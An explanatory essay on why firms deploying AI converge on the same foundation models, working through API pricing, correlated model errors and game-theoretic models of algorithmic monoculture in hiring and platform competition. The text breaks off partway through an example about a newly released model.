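# Why firms that deploy AI converge on the same foundation models

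## The deployer's choice and the terms needed to analyse it

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many firms adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. A deployer is a firm that uses such a model in its own product or decisions. Most deployers pay to use a developer's model instead of training their own, and they often choose the same one as their competitors. When many decision-makers rely on the same model, researchers call it monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety. In a polyculture, decision-makers rely on different models whose errors are at least partly independent.

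Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong and the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available to each firm. The farming comparison leaves out this harm, because it suggests that monoculture is harmful only when something fails.

### One firm's decision

Intercom, a software company, sells an automated agent called Fin that answers questions from other businesses' customers. The original Fin ran on OpenAI's technology, but Intercom moved to Claude for Fin 2 in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Claude had done well in a trial that an Intercom executive called a "Torture Test", and that no specific problem with OpenAI's product prompted the move. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude and so has an interest in the story, Intercom compared models on answer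 accuracy, customer satisfaction, response quality and resolution rate, the share of enquiries that the agent settles without a human. Intercom also kept using models from more than one supplier at the same time, which economists call multihoming. OpenAI describes the company using OpenAI models for its voice product and for a product that carries out tasks.

A similar firm choosing in December 2026 could start with a leading closed model, which customers can use only on its developer's terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens (short fragments of text) of input and $40 per million of output. The closest rival, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, costs the same, according to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). The cheaper candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which means anyone can download its parameters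 and run it. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives its price as $2 for input and $10 for output. On the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi scored 55 in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and just ahead of the Fable and Astra versions then on sale. Newer versions of both Fable and Astra have since come out, and a general index is a poor guide to how well a model handles refund requests.

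Suppose an average support conversation takes 20,000 tokens of input (instructions, help articles, the customer's messages) and 1,000 tokens of output. It costs 20 cents on either closed model and 5 cents on Kimi. Intercom charges its clients $0.99 per resolved case, according to VentureBeat, so the 15-cent difference is about 15% of that price.

### Who sells what to whom

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe a supply chain with several layers. Creators train models or modify existing ones. Inference providers run the computers on which the models answer requests. Aggregators such as OpenRouter put many models and providers behind one interface and can route each request by price or speed. OpenRouter charges 5.5% on the credits its users buy. Deployers come next, followed by end users. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for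 Generative Models*, point out that end users experience only the model the deployer has picked. "Provider" here means any firm that sells access to a model, whether or not it trained the model.

One company can occupy several layers. Anthropic creates Claude and sells access to it directly. Intercom replaced Claude as Fin's main answering model with its own model, Apex, which it built by further training an open-weight model it declines to name. Intercom then offered its models to other firms in *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*, becoming a provider as well as a deployer.

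Access runs through an API, the metered interface through which a deployer's software sends requests to a provider's model. Demirer and colleagues list four things that providers meter:

- prompt tokens, which the deployer sends
- completion tokens, which the model writes
- reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working towards an answer
- cache tokens, which are stretches of prompt that recur from call to call and that the provider can store and reread cheaply

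Caching alone can change the comparison. If 15,000 of the example's 20,000 input tokens are the same in every conversation, and Fable 5.2 rereads them at Anthropic's cache price of $0.20 per million, the cost falls from 20 cents to about 8. Other charges also affect the bill. OpenAI's rate card for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, doubles the input price for long prompts, adds 10% for processing in a chosen region and charges $10 per thousand web searches. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak and off-peak rates.

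How much sellers compete on price depends on who controls the model. On the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all selling the model at the same $8 and $40. For Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 26 providers, with input prices starting at $0.652. These providers also differ in how long they take to begin an answer, from under a second to nearly a minute.

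### Few suppliers, one model, the same mistakes

Many companies sell the same model, Kimi K3, which is one reason to distinguish between three conditions that people often treat as one. Concentration is the combined market share of the few largest suppliers. Monoculture is the extent to which deployers use the same model. Correlated errors are mistakes that different models or users make on the same cases more often than expected by chance.

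Suppose four deployers receive the same 100 customer questions, and each uses a model that gets 10 wrong. If the errors are independent, any two deployers will both be wrong on about one question, since 10% of 10% is 1%. The table gives three invented markets.

| Market | Sellers of access | Models in use | Questions that two deployers both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company sells four very different models | 1 | 4 | about 1 |
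| Four companies host one open-weight model | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Four companies sell four models with similar training | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With a single seller, one price rise or outage affects all four deployers, although their answers have little in common. With a single open-weight model, the sellers compete and an outage at one of them affects only one deployer, but a customer whom the model misunderstands gets the same wrong answer from all four. In practice the overlap would be somewhat below 10, because deployers give the model different instructions and documents. All four also depend on one creator for improvements, so the number of suppliers depends on whether one counts sellers or creators. In the market with similar training, a regulator would find neither a dominant seller nor a shared model, and a deployer that paid to switch models to set itself apart would gain very little.

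Two studies suggest that real models overlap in this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give a third. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies, which gives less reason to expect competition at the top of the market to produce variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training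 data.

How much of this overlap is excessive depends on what one expects from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards, adjusting for question difficulty because even unrelated models tend to fail hard questions together. Most of the excess correlation then shrank, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But when the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished, because a question that every OpenAI model fails then looks hard, and it returned when they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data cannot show whether the models share a quirk or the questions are simply hard. A customer who gets the same wrong answer from four firms is no better off if the question was hard, but the distinction matters for the remedy, since a differently trained model can correct a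 shared quirk but may do no better on a question that is hard for all of them.

### The private calculation

A deployer that already has a working product will move to another model if

Q − P − S − R > 0

where every term is in dollars per year. Q is the value of the gain in quality and P the increase in the price of access. S is the switching cost, meaning whatever the deployer must spend or risk to move a working product from one model to another, spread over the years it expects to stay. R is the profit it loses because the new model makes it more like its rivals. Q, P and R can each be negative: a move may bring lower quality, a lower price or a more distinctive product.

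Suppose a deployer handles a million conversations a year on one of the $8 models, without caching, and is considering Kimi, which would resolve two percentage points fewer cases. At $0.99 each, the 20,000 lost resolutions make Q about −$20,000. The saving of 15 cents per conversation makes P −$150,000. The deployer should therefore move if S and R together come to less than $130,000. A deployer already on Kimi would need the closed model to resolve about 15 points more to cover its higher price. This calculation probably understates the value of quality, since a client whose customers keep getting bad answers may cancel the contract. Still, Demirer and colleagues similarly infer from their usage data that, for many uses, the extra ability of the best models does not appear to justify the higher price.

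R is the hardest term to quantify, and Intercom is unusually open about it. In *Announcing Fin Apex*, Intercom argues that a firm on the same off-the-shelf model as everyone else has "no durable differentiation". Intercom had just launched its own model, so it had an interest in making this argument, but its figures give it some support. On Intercom's own benchmarks, which VentureBeat published, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of cases, against 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly a fifth of the cost. At Fin's volume of about two million cases a week, the two extra points are worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million a year, or at most $50,000 for each of the 60 people in Intercom's AI group. The case for Apex must therefore rest mainly on lower running costs and on having a model that competitors cannot rent.

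Many effects of the deployer's choice are externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on others and so do not enter the deployer's calculation. R includes the deployer's own loss from resembling its rivals but not the rivals' loss from resembling it. A person wrongly refused by one firm's model may also be refused by the next firm's. When many firms depend on one provider, an outage can stop services that customers would otherwise have used as substitutes for each other. Others can also benefit, because each new deployer of a popular model adds to the stock of engineers who know it and tools that work with it.

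### How good choices can add up to a bad result

Game theory is the standard way to study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two competing deployers, A and B, can each keep a separate model or adopt a common one that is somewhat better. The invented figures below are yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps a separate model | B adopts the common model |
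|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a separate model** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A adopts the common model** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its separate model, A earns 12 by adopting the common model and 10 by keeping its own. If B adopts the common model, A earns 8 by adopting it too and 7 by keeping its own. Adopting is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does, and by symmetry it is dominant for B. Both adopt and earn 8 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. But each would have earned 10 if both had kept their separate models. The externality explains the gap, because the first firm to adopt gains 2 and reduces its rival's earnings by 3, and the second gains 1 and reduces its rival's earnings by 4.

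The price of anarchy measures the lost welfare by dividing the best achievable total welfare by the total welfare of the worst equilibrium. Here it is 20 divided by 16, or 1.25. A value of 1 would mean that no welfare is lost.

Small changes to the bottom right-hand cell change the result. If both firms earned 11 when they shared the common model, adopting it would still be the dominant strategy, and convergence would be the best outcome for both. If they earned only 6 each, neither firm would have a dominant strategy. Once one adopted, the other would do better by staying separate. Their total would be 19, giving a price of anarchy of about 1.05. In this example, a severe penalty for resemblance therefore does less harm than a moderate one, because it stops the second firm from adopting the common model.

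The verdict also depends on whose welfare is counted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add up the firms' utilities, while Wei and colleagues add up the quality that users receive from the best platform available to them. Suppose that, in the original table, the firms compete harder when both use the common model, and their customers gain $5 million a year from better answers and lower prices, with no such gain in the other three cells. The total is then $21 million, more than the $20 million from separate models, so the outcome that both firms regret is the best one overall. A and B would want a contract to keep their models separate, but their customers would have reason to object. Analysing any market in which deployers converge on a model therefore requires knowing who gains, who loses, and whether the firms would choose differently if they could make a binding agreement.

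## Two employers and one ranking algorithm

In the example of deployers A and B, the loss from resembling a rival was an assumption. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive it from a model of hiring, where it arises because two employers cannot hire the same candidate. The algorithm in their model can be any ranking tool that a vendor sells to both employers, such as a foundation model that reads and ranks job applications.

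### The model

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm sees only a ranking of the pool, which may put some candidates in the wrong order. The firms hire one after the other, in random order. The first firm takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available. Candidates accept any offer. Social welfare is the combined true value of the two hires.

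Before hiring starts, each firm chooses whether to rank candidates using the algorithm or a private evaluator, such as its own recruiter. A private evaluator's mistakes are independent of the other firm's. If both firms use the algorithm, they receive the same ranking, including any mistakes.

The parameter θ measures how accurate a ranking is. The probability of each possible ranking must change smoothly with θ, and the probability of the correct ranking must approach 1 as θ grows without limit. A higher θ must also give a better top choice on average, and after some candidates have left the list, the top choice among the rest must be at least as good on average. Both evaluators are equally accurate, the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and the firms know both levels of accuracy.

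### An example with three candidates

The numbers in this example are constructed. They use the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

probability of a ranking = φ^(−d) ÷ Z

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The accuracy φ can be any number above 1 (in the general notation, θ = φ − 1). When φ = 2, each additional pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability.

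Suppose three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the evaluators have an accuracy of 2 and the algorithm has an accuracy of 2.2. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, the middle one 29% and the worst one 14%. The algorithm is only slightly better, at 60%, 27% and 12%. A firm that hires first gets a candidate worth 0.714 on average with its evaluator and 0.739 with the algorithm.

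The second firm's result depends on both firms' choices. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the candidate ranked second, because the first is already taken. In this example the best and worst candidates are equally likely to be ranked second, so the hire is worth 0.5 on average, the same as a candidate picked at random from the pool. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it ranks the remaining candidates independently. For example, the evaluator ranks the middle candidate above the worst two times in three, and the best above the worst 76% of the time. Averaging over the candidates the first firm may have hired, weighted by how likely the algorithm was to rank each one first, gives 0.513. The same method produces the other entries below.

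| Symbol | Situation | Average value of the hire |
|---|---|---|
| U(H) | hires first, using its evaluator | 0.714 |
| U(A) | hires first, using the algorithm | 0.739 |
| U(HH) | hires second with its evaluator, after a rival that used an evaluator | 0.527 |
| U(AH) | hires second with its evaluator, after a rival that used the algorithm | 0.513 |
| U(HA) | hires second with the algorithm, after a rival that used an evaluator | 0.543 |
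| U(AA) | hires second with the algorithm, after a rival that used it too | 0.500 |

Each firm has an even chance of going first, so its expected payoff is the average of its payoffs from going first and going second. Each cell lists Firm 1's payoff first.

| | Firm 2 uses its evaluator | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its evaluator** | 0.621, 0.621 | 0.614, 0.641 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 0.641, 0.614 | 0.619, 0.619 |

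Using the algorithm is a dominant strategy because it yields 0.641 instead of 0.621 against a rival that uses an evaluator, and 0.619 instead of 0.614 against a rival that uses the algorithm. But when both firms use the algorithm, each gets 0.619, slightly less than the 0.621 each would get if both used evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

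The first adoption here raises the two firms' total welfare, whereas each adoption reduced the total in the table of profits for deployers A and B. The first firm to adopt gains 0.020 and its rival loses 0.007. The second adopter gains 0.006 and its rival loses 0.021. Total welfare is 1.241 when neither firm uses the algorithm, 1.254 when only one does and 1.239 when both do. If the firms could make a binding agreement, their best deal would be for one of them to use the algorithm and compensate the other. The price of anarchy is 1.254 divided by 1.239, or about 1.01.

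### Why a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

The general theorem rests on two conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan call one of them a preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and suppose they disagree about who is best. The candidate at the top of π must still be worth more, on average, than the candidate in second place on π:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

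σ's disagreement is evidence against π's top choice, and it could in principle be strong enough to make the runner-up the better choice. In the constructed example, where both rankings have an accuracy of 2, the top choice is still ahead by 1/21, or about 0.048.

Under this condition, the firm that hires second does better on average with an independent ranking than with a copy of the first firm's. Suppose the first firm used σ. If σ and the independent ranking π have the same top candidate, the second firm must hire the runner-up from whichever ranking it uses, and the two runners-up are worth the same on average. If the top candidates differ, a firm using π gets π's top choice, while a firm using σ gets σ's runner-up, who is worth the same on average as π's runner-up. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee filling two posts. After it ranks the candidates and hires the top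 one, it can either hire the runner-up or meet the next day to rank everyone again, and it should meet again if the condition holds.

The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that a firm hiring second with its own evaluator does better, on average, when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. In the example, the second firm gets 0.527 after a rival that used an evaluator and 0.513 after a rival that used the algorithm, because the rival with the algorithm is more likely to have hired the best candidate.

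For the algorithm to be dominant, it must be the better choice against either kind of rival:

U(A) + U(HA) > U(H) + U(HH), if the rival uses its evaluator

U(A) + U(AA) > U(H) + U(AH), if the rival uses the algorithm

The inequality for a rival that uses an evaluator always holds, because the rival's choice is independent of the algorithm's ranking. The firm therefore does better with the more accurate ranking when it goes first and no worse when it goes second. Against a rival that uses the algorithm, the extra accuracy has to make up for the loss of independence.

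Imagine an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. U(A) then equals U(H), and the preference for the first position makes U(AA) smaller than U(AH), so a firm facing a rival with the algorithm would keep its evaluator. Now let the algorithm improve. When it is nearly perfect the firm will certainly want it. Because the payoffs change smoothly, there must be a level in between at which the firm is indifferent:

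U(A) + U(AA) = U(H) + U(AH)

The left side is also total welfare when both firms use the algorithm. Total welfare when both use evaluators is U(H) + U(HH), and the preference for weaker competition makes U(HH) larger than U(AH). So at the point of indifference, two firms using the algorithm do worse in total than two using evaluators. If the algorithm then improves slightly, using it becomes strictly dominant, but welfare changes too little to make up the difference. For any level of evaluator accuracy, there is therefore a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better in total with evaluators.

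At the point of indifference a firm gains nothing from adopting the algorithm, but its rival's adoption has already cost it something.

### How narrow the case is

The theorem shows that an improvement can be harmful, but the range of harmful improvements may be small. If we keep the three candidates and the evaluators' accuracy of 2, we can solve for the accuracy levels at which the outcome changes.

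| Algorithm's accuracy | What the firms do | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.14 | one adopts, the other keeps its evaluator | the highest of the three arrangements |
| 2.14 to 2.22 | both adopt | lower than with two evaluators |
| 2.22 to about 2.5 | both adopt | higher than with two evaluators, lower than if only one adopted |
| above about 2.5 | both adopt | the highest of the three arrangements |

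Between 2 and 2.14 there is also an equilibrium in which each firm adopts the algorithm with some probability. The paradox occurs only between 2.14 and 2.22. A much better algorithm does no harm here, because it nearly always identifies the two best people, so it hardly matters that both firms use the same list. The risk comes from an algorithm that is better by enough that both firms adopt it, but not by enough to make up for the separate opinions they give up.

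The result also depends on how independent the evaluators are. If the two evaluators produce the same ranking one time in ten because they share a source, and are independent otherwise, total welfare with two evaluators falls to about 1.239, the same as with the algorithm, and the paradox disappears. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object more generally that independent errors are implausible, because hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Foundation models often make the same mistakes, so an employer choosing between the popular model and another foundation model probably has less independence to lose than the theorem assumes.

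Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses. In one, three candidates have values drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero and are ranked by those values plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. For some accuracy levels, welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm than with two evaluators. Another has three firms and four candidates with random values between 0 and 1, with Mallows accuracies of 1.75 for the evaluators and 2 for the algorithm. All three firms adopt the algorithm and get about 0.551 each, against 0.552 with evaluators. A loss of 0.2% would be hard for any employer to notice, and harder still to trace to its choice of software.

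With more firms, the choices become less regular. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed the best choices for five firms that hire in a fixed, known order from six candidates. The first firm uses the algorithm whenever it is more accurate than the firm's own evaluator. Each of the 16 possible combinations of the other four firms' choices occurs at some pair of accuracy levels. For example, a firm may use its own evaluator after two others have used the algorithm, and the next firm may then use the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof covers only two firms, and they left the general case open.

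### When the conditions fail

Whether independence has any value depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, whatever the candidates are worth. They also hold for three candidates when the errors come from Gaussian noise, or from Laplacian noise, which has a sharper peak and produces extreme errors more often.

The effect disappears under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing names one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be picked at each draw. Once the first firm has hired its candidate, the next name on the shared list has the same odds of being a good candidate as a new name drawn from those who remain. The second firm therefore gains nothing from a separate ranking and should use the most accurate one.

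Kleinberg and Raghavan even found a case, with 15 candidates and Laplacian noise, in which the preference reverses and the firm that hires second does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. They could not say whether the Gaussian result extends beyond three candidates, but an analyst can check both conditions for a particular set of candidates and errors by simulating them.

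The preference for weaker competition can also fail, because a more accurate competitor can leave the second firm an easier choice. In a counterexample with candidates worth 3, 2 and 0, the algorithm is no more likely than an evaluator to pick the best candidate, but it picks the middle candidate instead of the worst slightly more often. When the middle candidate is taken, the second firm chooses between 3 and 0, which its evaluator nearly always gets right. A less accurate competitor more often takes the worst candidate, leaving a choice between 3 and 2 that the evaluator gets wrong about a quarter of the time.

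The theorem is most general under the Mallows model, but in that model an evaluator is as likely to confuse a brilliant candidate with a hopeless one ranked next to them as to confuse two near-equals in neighbouring positions. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that this permits arbitrarily large harm and advise interpreting the result cautiously.

### A limit on the loss

The 2021 paper left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that the price of anarchy in a more general version of the game is at most 2, so firms that choose for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible welfare. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The general version allows any number of firms, shared algorithms and private evaluators, with different levels of accuracy, and does not require a dominant strategy.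 It also covers firms that choose at random or learn from experience, as long as in the long run they have no reason to regret their pattern of choices.

The bound assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings satisfy stochastic consistency. This means that, given the positions of all other candidates, the better of any two candidates is at least as likely as the worse one to take the higher of the two remaining positions. Rankings from the Mallows model used here have this property, as do rankings from independent Gaussian or Laplacian noise.

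To follow the proof, compare an equilibrium with the best arrangement, keeping the order of hiring the same. For each firm, find the candidate it would hire in the best arrangement. Some of these candidates are "snatched", meaning that in the equilibrium a firm earlier in the order has already taken them. The rest are "available" when the firm's turn comes. Averaged over all the possible rankings and hiring orders, the two groups together make up the best total:

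best total = snatched + available

The snatched candidates all have jobs in the equilibrium, so the equilibrium total includes their value. Since no candidate has a negative value, that total is at least as large as the snatched candidates' combined value.

For the available part, suppose one firm alone switches to the source of advice it would use in the best arrangement. If its candidate from that arrangement is still available, it hires that person or someone higher on the same list. Stochastic consistency ensures that a higher-placed candidate is on average at least as good, even allowing for what might be inferred from the candidate's availability. The payoffs each firm would get by switching alone therefore add up to at least the available part. In an equilibrium no firm can gain by switching, so the firms' actual payoffs also add up to at least that much.

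Since the equilibrium total is no smaller than either part, it must be at least half of their sum.

No limit lower than 2 holds in general, because Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a market that comes arbitrarily close to 2. With 20 firms, the market has about a million candidates. One is worth 1, another can be worth 0.9, and the rest are worth nothing. The firms can choose between two shared algorithms. The first always ranks the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. The second always places both valuable candidates somewhere in the top 20. If all the firms use the second algorithm, they hire both valuable candidates, for a total of 1.9. If all use the first, the total is barely above 1, since only the firm that goes first gets anyone of value. But when all use the first, each firm expects 0.05 and would expect slightly less if it switched alone, so none switches.

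In this extreme case, the best arrangement is also a monoculture, but on a different algorithm. The bound therefore limits the damage from any self-interested choice. It could be loose for the harm in the 2021 paper, where firms give up independent evaluators for a shared tool. It remains unclear how close that harm can come to half.

### Where the limit does not apply

If rankings can violate stochastic consistency without restriction, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In the example that Kleinberg and colleagues give, a shared algorithm finds one good candidate and then lists all the worthless ones, while private evaluators would have led the firms to a whole group of useful people. Using the algorithm is still the dominant strategy, because each firm hopes to go first. The authors call the example unrealistic, but milder violations are easy to imagine. An algorithm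 with a bias against some group may regularly place its members below weaker candidates. If the correct order of any pair is always at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit on the price of anarchy becomes

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.1 this is about 2.2, and with δ at 0.5 it is 5.

Negative values are a more common problem, since an employee can produce less than their wage. The 2021 paper allows for this and includes cases in which the best possible welfare is positive but equilibrium welfare is negative. In those cases, the ratio between the two cannot measure the loss.

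The constructed example shows how this happens. Suppose each firm must pay a wage of 0.615, whomever it hires. The wage does not affect the choice of ranking, because the firm pays it in every case. But the best total falls from 1.254 to 0.024, and the total when both firms use the algorithm falls from 1.239 to 0.009. The price of anarchy rises from 1.01 to about 2.8. At a wage of 0.62, two firms with evaluators would make a tiny profit together, and two firms with the algorithm make a loss. The absolute difference between them is the same as before. (A real employer that expected a loss could leave the post empty, but the model requires each firm to hire.)

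The same arithmetic affects the 4% loss in the Gaussian example, where the candidates' values are centred on zero. A percentage of a quantity that can be close to zero is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

### Whether a possible loss of half is reassuring

Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer "rather reassuring", and it is by the standards of their field. The worst-case ratio here stays at 2 however many firms take part, whereas it grows with the square root of the number of firms in hiring games of this type where firms value candidates differently and there are as many firms as candidates. Hedden and Raghavan call the gap in the 2021 paper, which Raghavan co-wrote, "modest", and read the bound as evidence that market forces limit monoculture. If a shared algorithm missed enough good candidates, a firm could profit by looking for them elsewhere.

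That argument is sound but incomplete, because the original paradox arises in a market where firms are free to look elsewhere and choose not to. When a firm searches independently, part of the benefit goes to its rival, which faces weaker competition for the candidates it wants. The bound limits the resulting loss to half of all the value from hiring, which would still be enormous in any real labour market. The case for calling the effect modest rests on worked examples with losses of a few per cent or less, but these examples are too few and too stylised to establish what is typical.

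Profit after wages matters more to an employer than total output. If the best arrangement gave each firm an employee who produced $120,000 a year, the bound would guarantee an average of only $60,000. At a wage of $70,000, a profit of $50,000 per employee could become a loss of $10,000, and the bound would still hold. The bound also doesn't cover outcomes for applicants, including those the shared ranking places too low for any employer to hire.

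The loss also depends on how firms can use a shared ranking. In the models above, they choose a source of advice and then follow it. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that all use one algorithm but choose which candidates to pursue. In equilibrium, the firms spread their interviews across different people, and the price of anarchy approaches 1. But this requires firms to know how many rivals are pursuing each candidate, and they generally cannot infer that from their own hiring records. Hedden and Raghavan instead suggest a shared algorithm that pools the firms' separate evaluations. In their simulations of firms hiring in turn, it selected slightly better candidates than independent evaluators did, though they doubt that collecting every firm's judgments would be practical.

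All of these results depend on scarcity. Two employers cannot hire the same person, so the second one suffers when its list is identical to the first one's. Customer-service agents don't have this problem, because they can give the same correct answer to different customers. A deployer such as Intercom may still lose business by offering the same product as its rivals, but that loss would come from its customers' choices, which this model leaves out.

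## Software platforms choosing from the same pool of models

Wei and colleagues study competition for users among software platforms as a three-layer game. Developers supply a common pool of models, each platform picks one, and users go to the platform that serves them best. Canva, a design service that builds in image models such as Stable Diffusion, is one such platform. Platforms converge when they attract more users by sharing a popular model than by catering to the users it serves poorly. This can happen even when another model would be better for users on average.

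### How the game works

Users fall into groups with different needs. Each model has a score for each group, which is the average quality of its output as judged by that group. Everyone in a group goes to the platform whose model scores highest for that group, or the group divides evenly between platforms that tie. A platform's payoff is the share of all users it attracts, multiplied by its model's score for them. This payoff fits a firm such as Intercom, which earns more from the same enquiries if its agent resolves more of them.

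User welfare is the average score that users receive from the best platform available to them. It equals the platforms' combined payoff because users always find that platform.

Wei and colleagues split each payoff into two parts. The average score, T, is the model's score averaged over all users. The deviation advantage, δ, captures what the platform gains from the groups it attracts and loses from the groups it does not. Suppose there are N platforms, and A of them tie for the best score with some group. Each of those A platforms counts (N − A)/A times its score for that group, and every other platform counts minus its score. Weighting these amounts by the size of each group and adding them up gives δ, and then

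payoff = (T + δ) ÷ N

In an equilibrium, no platform can raise its own T + δ by switching alone. If all the platforms use the same model m, they tie for every group and δ is zero. They will all stay if, for every other model k,

T(m) ≥ T(k) + δ(k)

where δ(k) is the deviation advantage of one platform that moves to k while the rest stay on m. If all the platforms use different models, the T + δ of each must be at least as high as it could get from any other model in the pool.

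Sometimes no set of fixed choices is stable. In one of the paper's examples, three models beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Whichever of two platforms is behind can raise its payoff from 0.067 to 0.10 by switching models, which puts its rival behind.

### Two markets with the same average scores

Take two groups of equal size, and call them writers and programmers. The pool contains two models with these scores:

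| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Programmers | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Average score | 0.625 | 0.825 |

Two platforms then face these payoffs, with Platform 1's first:

| | Platform 2 picks Model 1 | Platform 2 picks Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform 1 picks Model 1** | 0.3125, 0.3125 | 0.45, 0.40 |
| **Platform 1 picks Model 2** | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.4125, 0.4125 |

If both platforms used Model 2, each would serve half of the users and earn 0.4125. But either could then switch to Model 1, win all the writers and earn 0.45. In the formula, Model 1's average score of 0.625 plus its deviation advantage of 0.275 exceeds Model 2's average score of 0.825. The platforms therefore choose different models. The one using Model 2 earns 0.40, which is less than if both used Model 2 but more than the 0.3125 it would earn if both used Model 1. Users also benefit, because their average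 score is 0.85 instead of 0.825.

If the scores were instead 0.60 and 0.65 for Model 1, and 0.70 and 0.95 for Model 2, the averages would still be 0.625 and 0.825, but Model 2 would be better for both groups. A platform that chose Model 1 against a rival with Model 2 would attract nobody, so both would choose Model 2 and earn 0.4125 each. Users would lose nothing from this monoculture, because no one in either group would be better off with Model 1.

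Ranking models by average score could not distinguish these two markets, which differ by a lead of 0.05 among writers. Because everyone in a group chooses the same model, that small lead wins half the market.

Even when platforms choose different models, users may not get the best result. In another of the paper's examples, with three groups and three models, two platforms settle on different models that give users a result of 0.739, but another pair of models would have given them 0.753.

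### When one group is large

In the market that split, both platforms choose Model 1 if writers make up 60% of users. When both use Model 1, each earns 0.34. A platform that switched to Model 2 would win all the programmers but earn only 0.32. If its rival uses Model 2, a platform earns 0.54 with Model 1 and 0.415 with Model 2. Model 1 is therefore a dominant strategy, and each platform earns 0.34, although each would earn 0.415 if both used Model 2.

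Users also do badly, averaging 0.68, compared with 0.83 if both platforms used Model 2 and 0.86 if the platforms chose different models. Only the programmers lose, scoring 0.35 instead of 0.80, while the writers score 0.05 more than they would with Model 2.

Direct comparison of the payoffs shows that both platforms choose Model 1 once writers exceed about 58% of users. Both choose Model 2 once programmers exceed about 54%. Wei and colleagues offer a general formula for the size at which a dominant group pulls every platform onto its favourite model:

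share of users ≥ 1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ)

Here ρ is the model's lead with the dominant group, and Γ is the largest gap between models for any other group. For writers and Model 1, ρ is 0.05 and Γ is 0.45, which gives a threshold of about 95%, far above the true figure. For programmers and Model 2, the formula gives 18%, which is too low, since programmers are 50% of users in the paper's own example and the platforms still split. The error in the proof is to cap the gain from switching at the difference in scores, when a platform that switches takes an entire group from its rivals.

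A large enough majority can still make it unprofitable to serve anyone else, although this is harder with more competitors. When there are three platforms and 60% of users are writers, two platforms choose Model 1 and earn 0.27 each, the third chooses Model 2 and earns 0.32, and users get the full 0.86.

### How a new model can lower user welfare

When the groups are equal in size, the platforms choose different models and users receive 0.85. A developer now releases Model 3, which scores 0.91 with writers and 0.77 with programmers. Its average of 0.84 is the highest in the pool.

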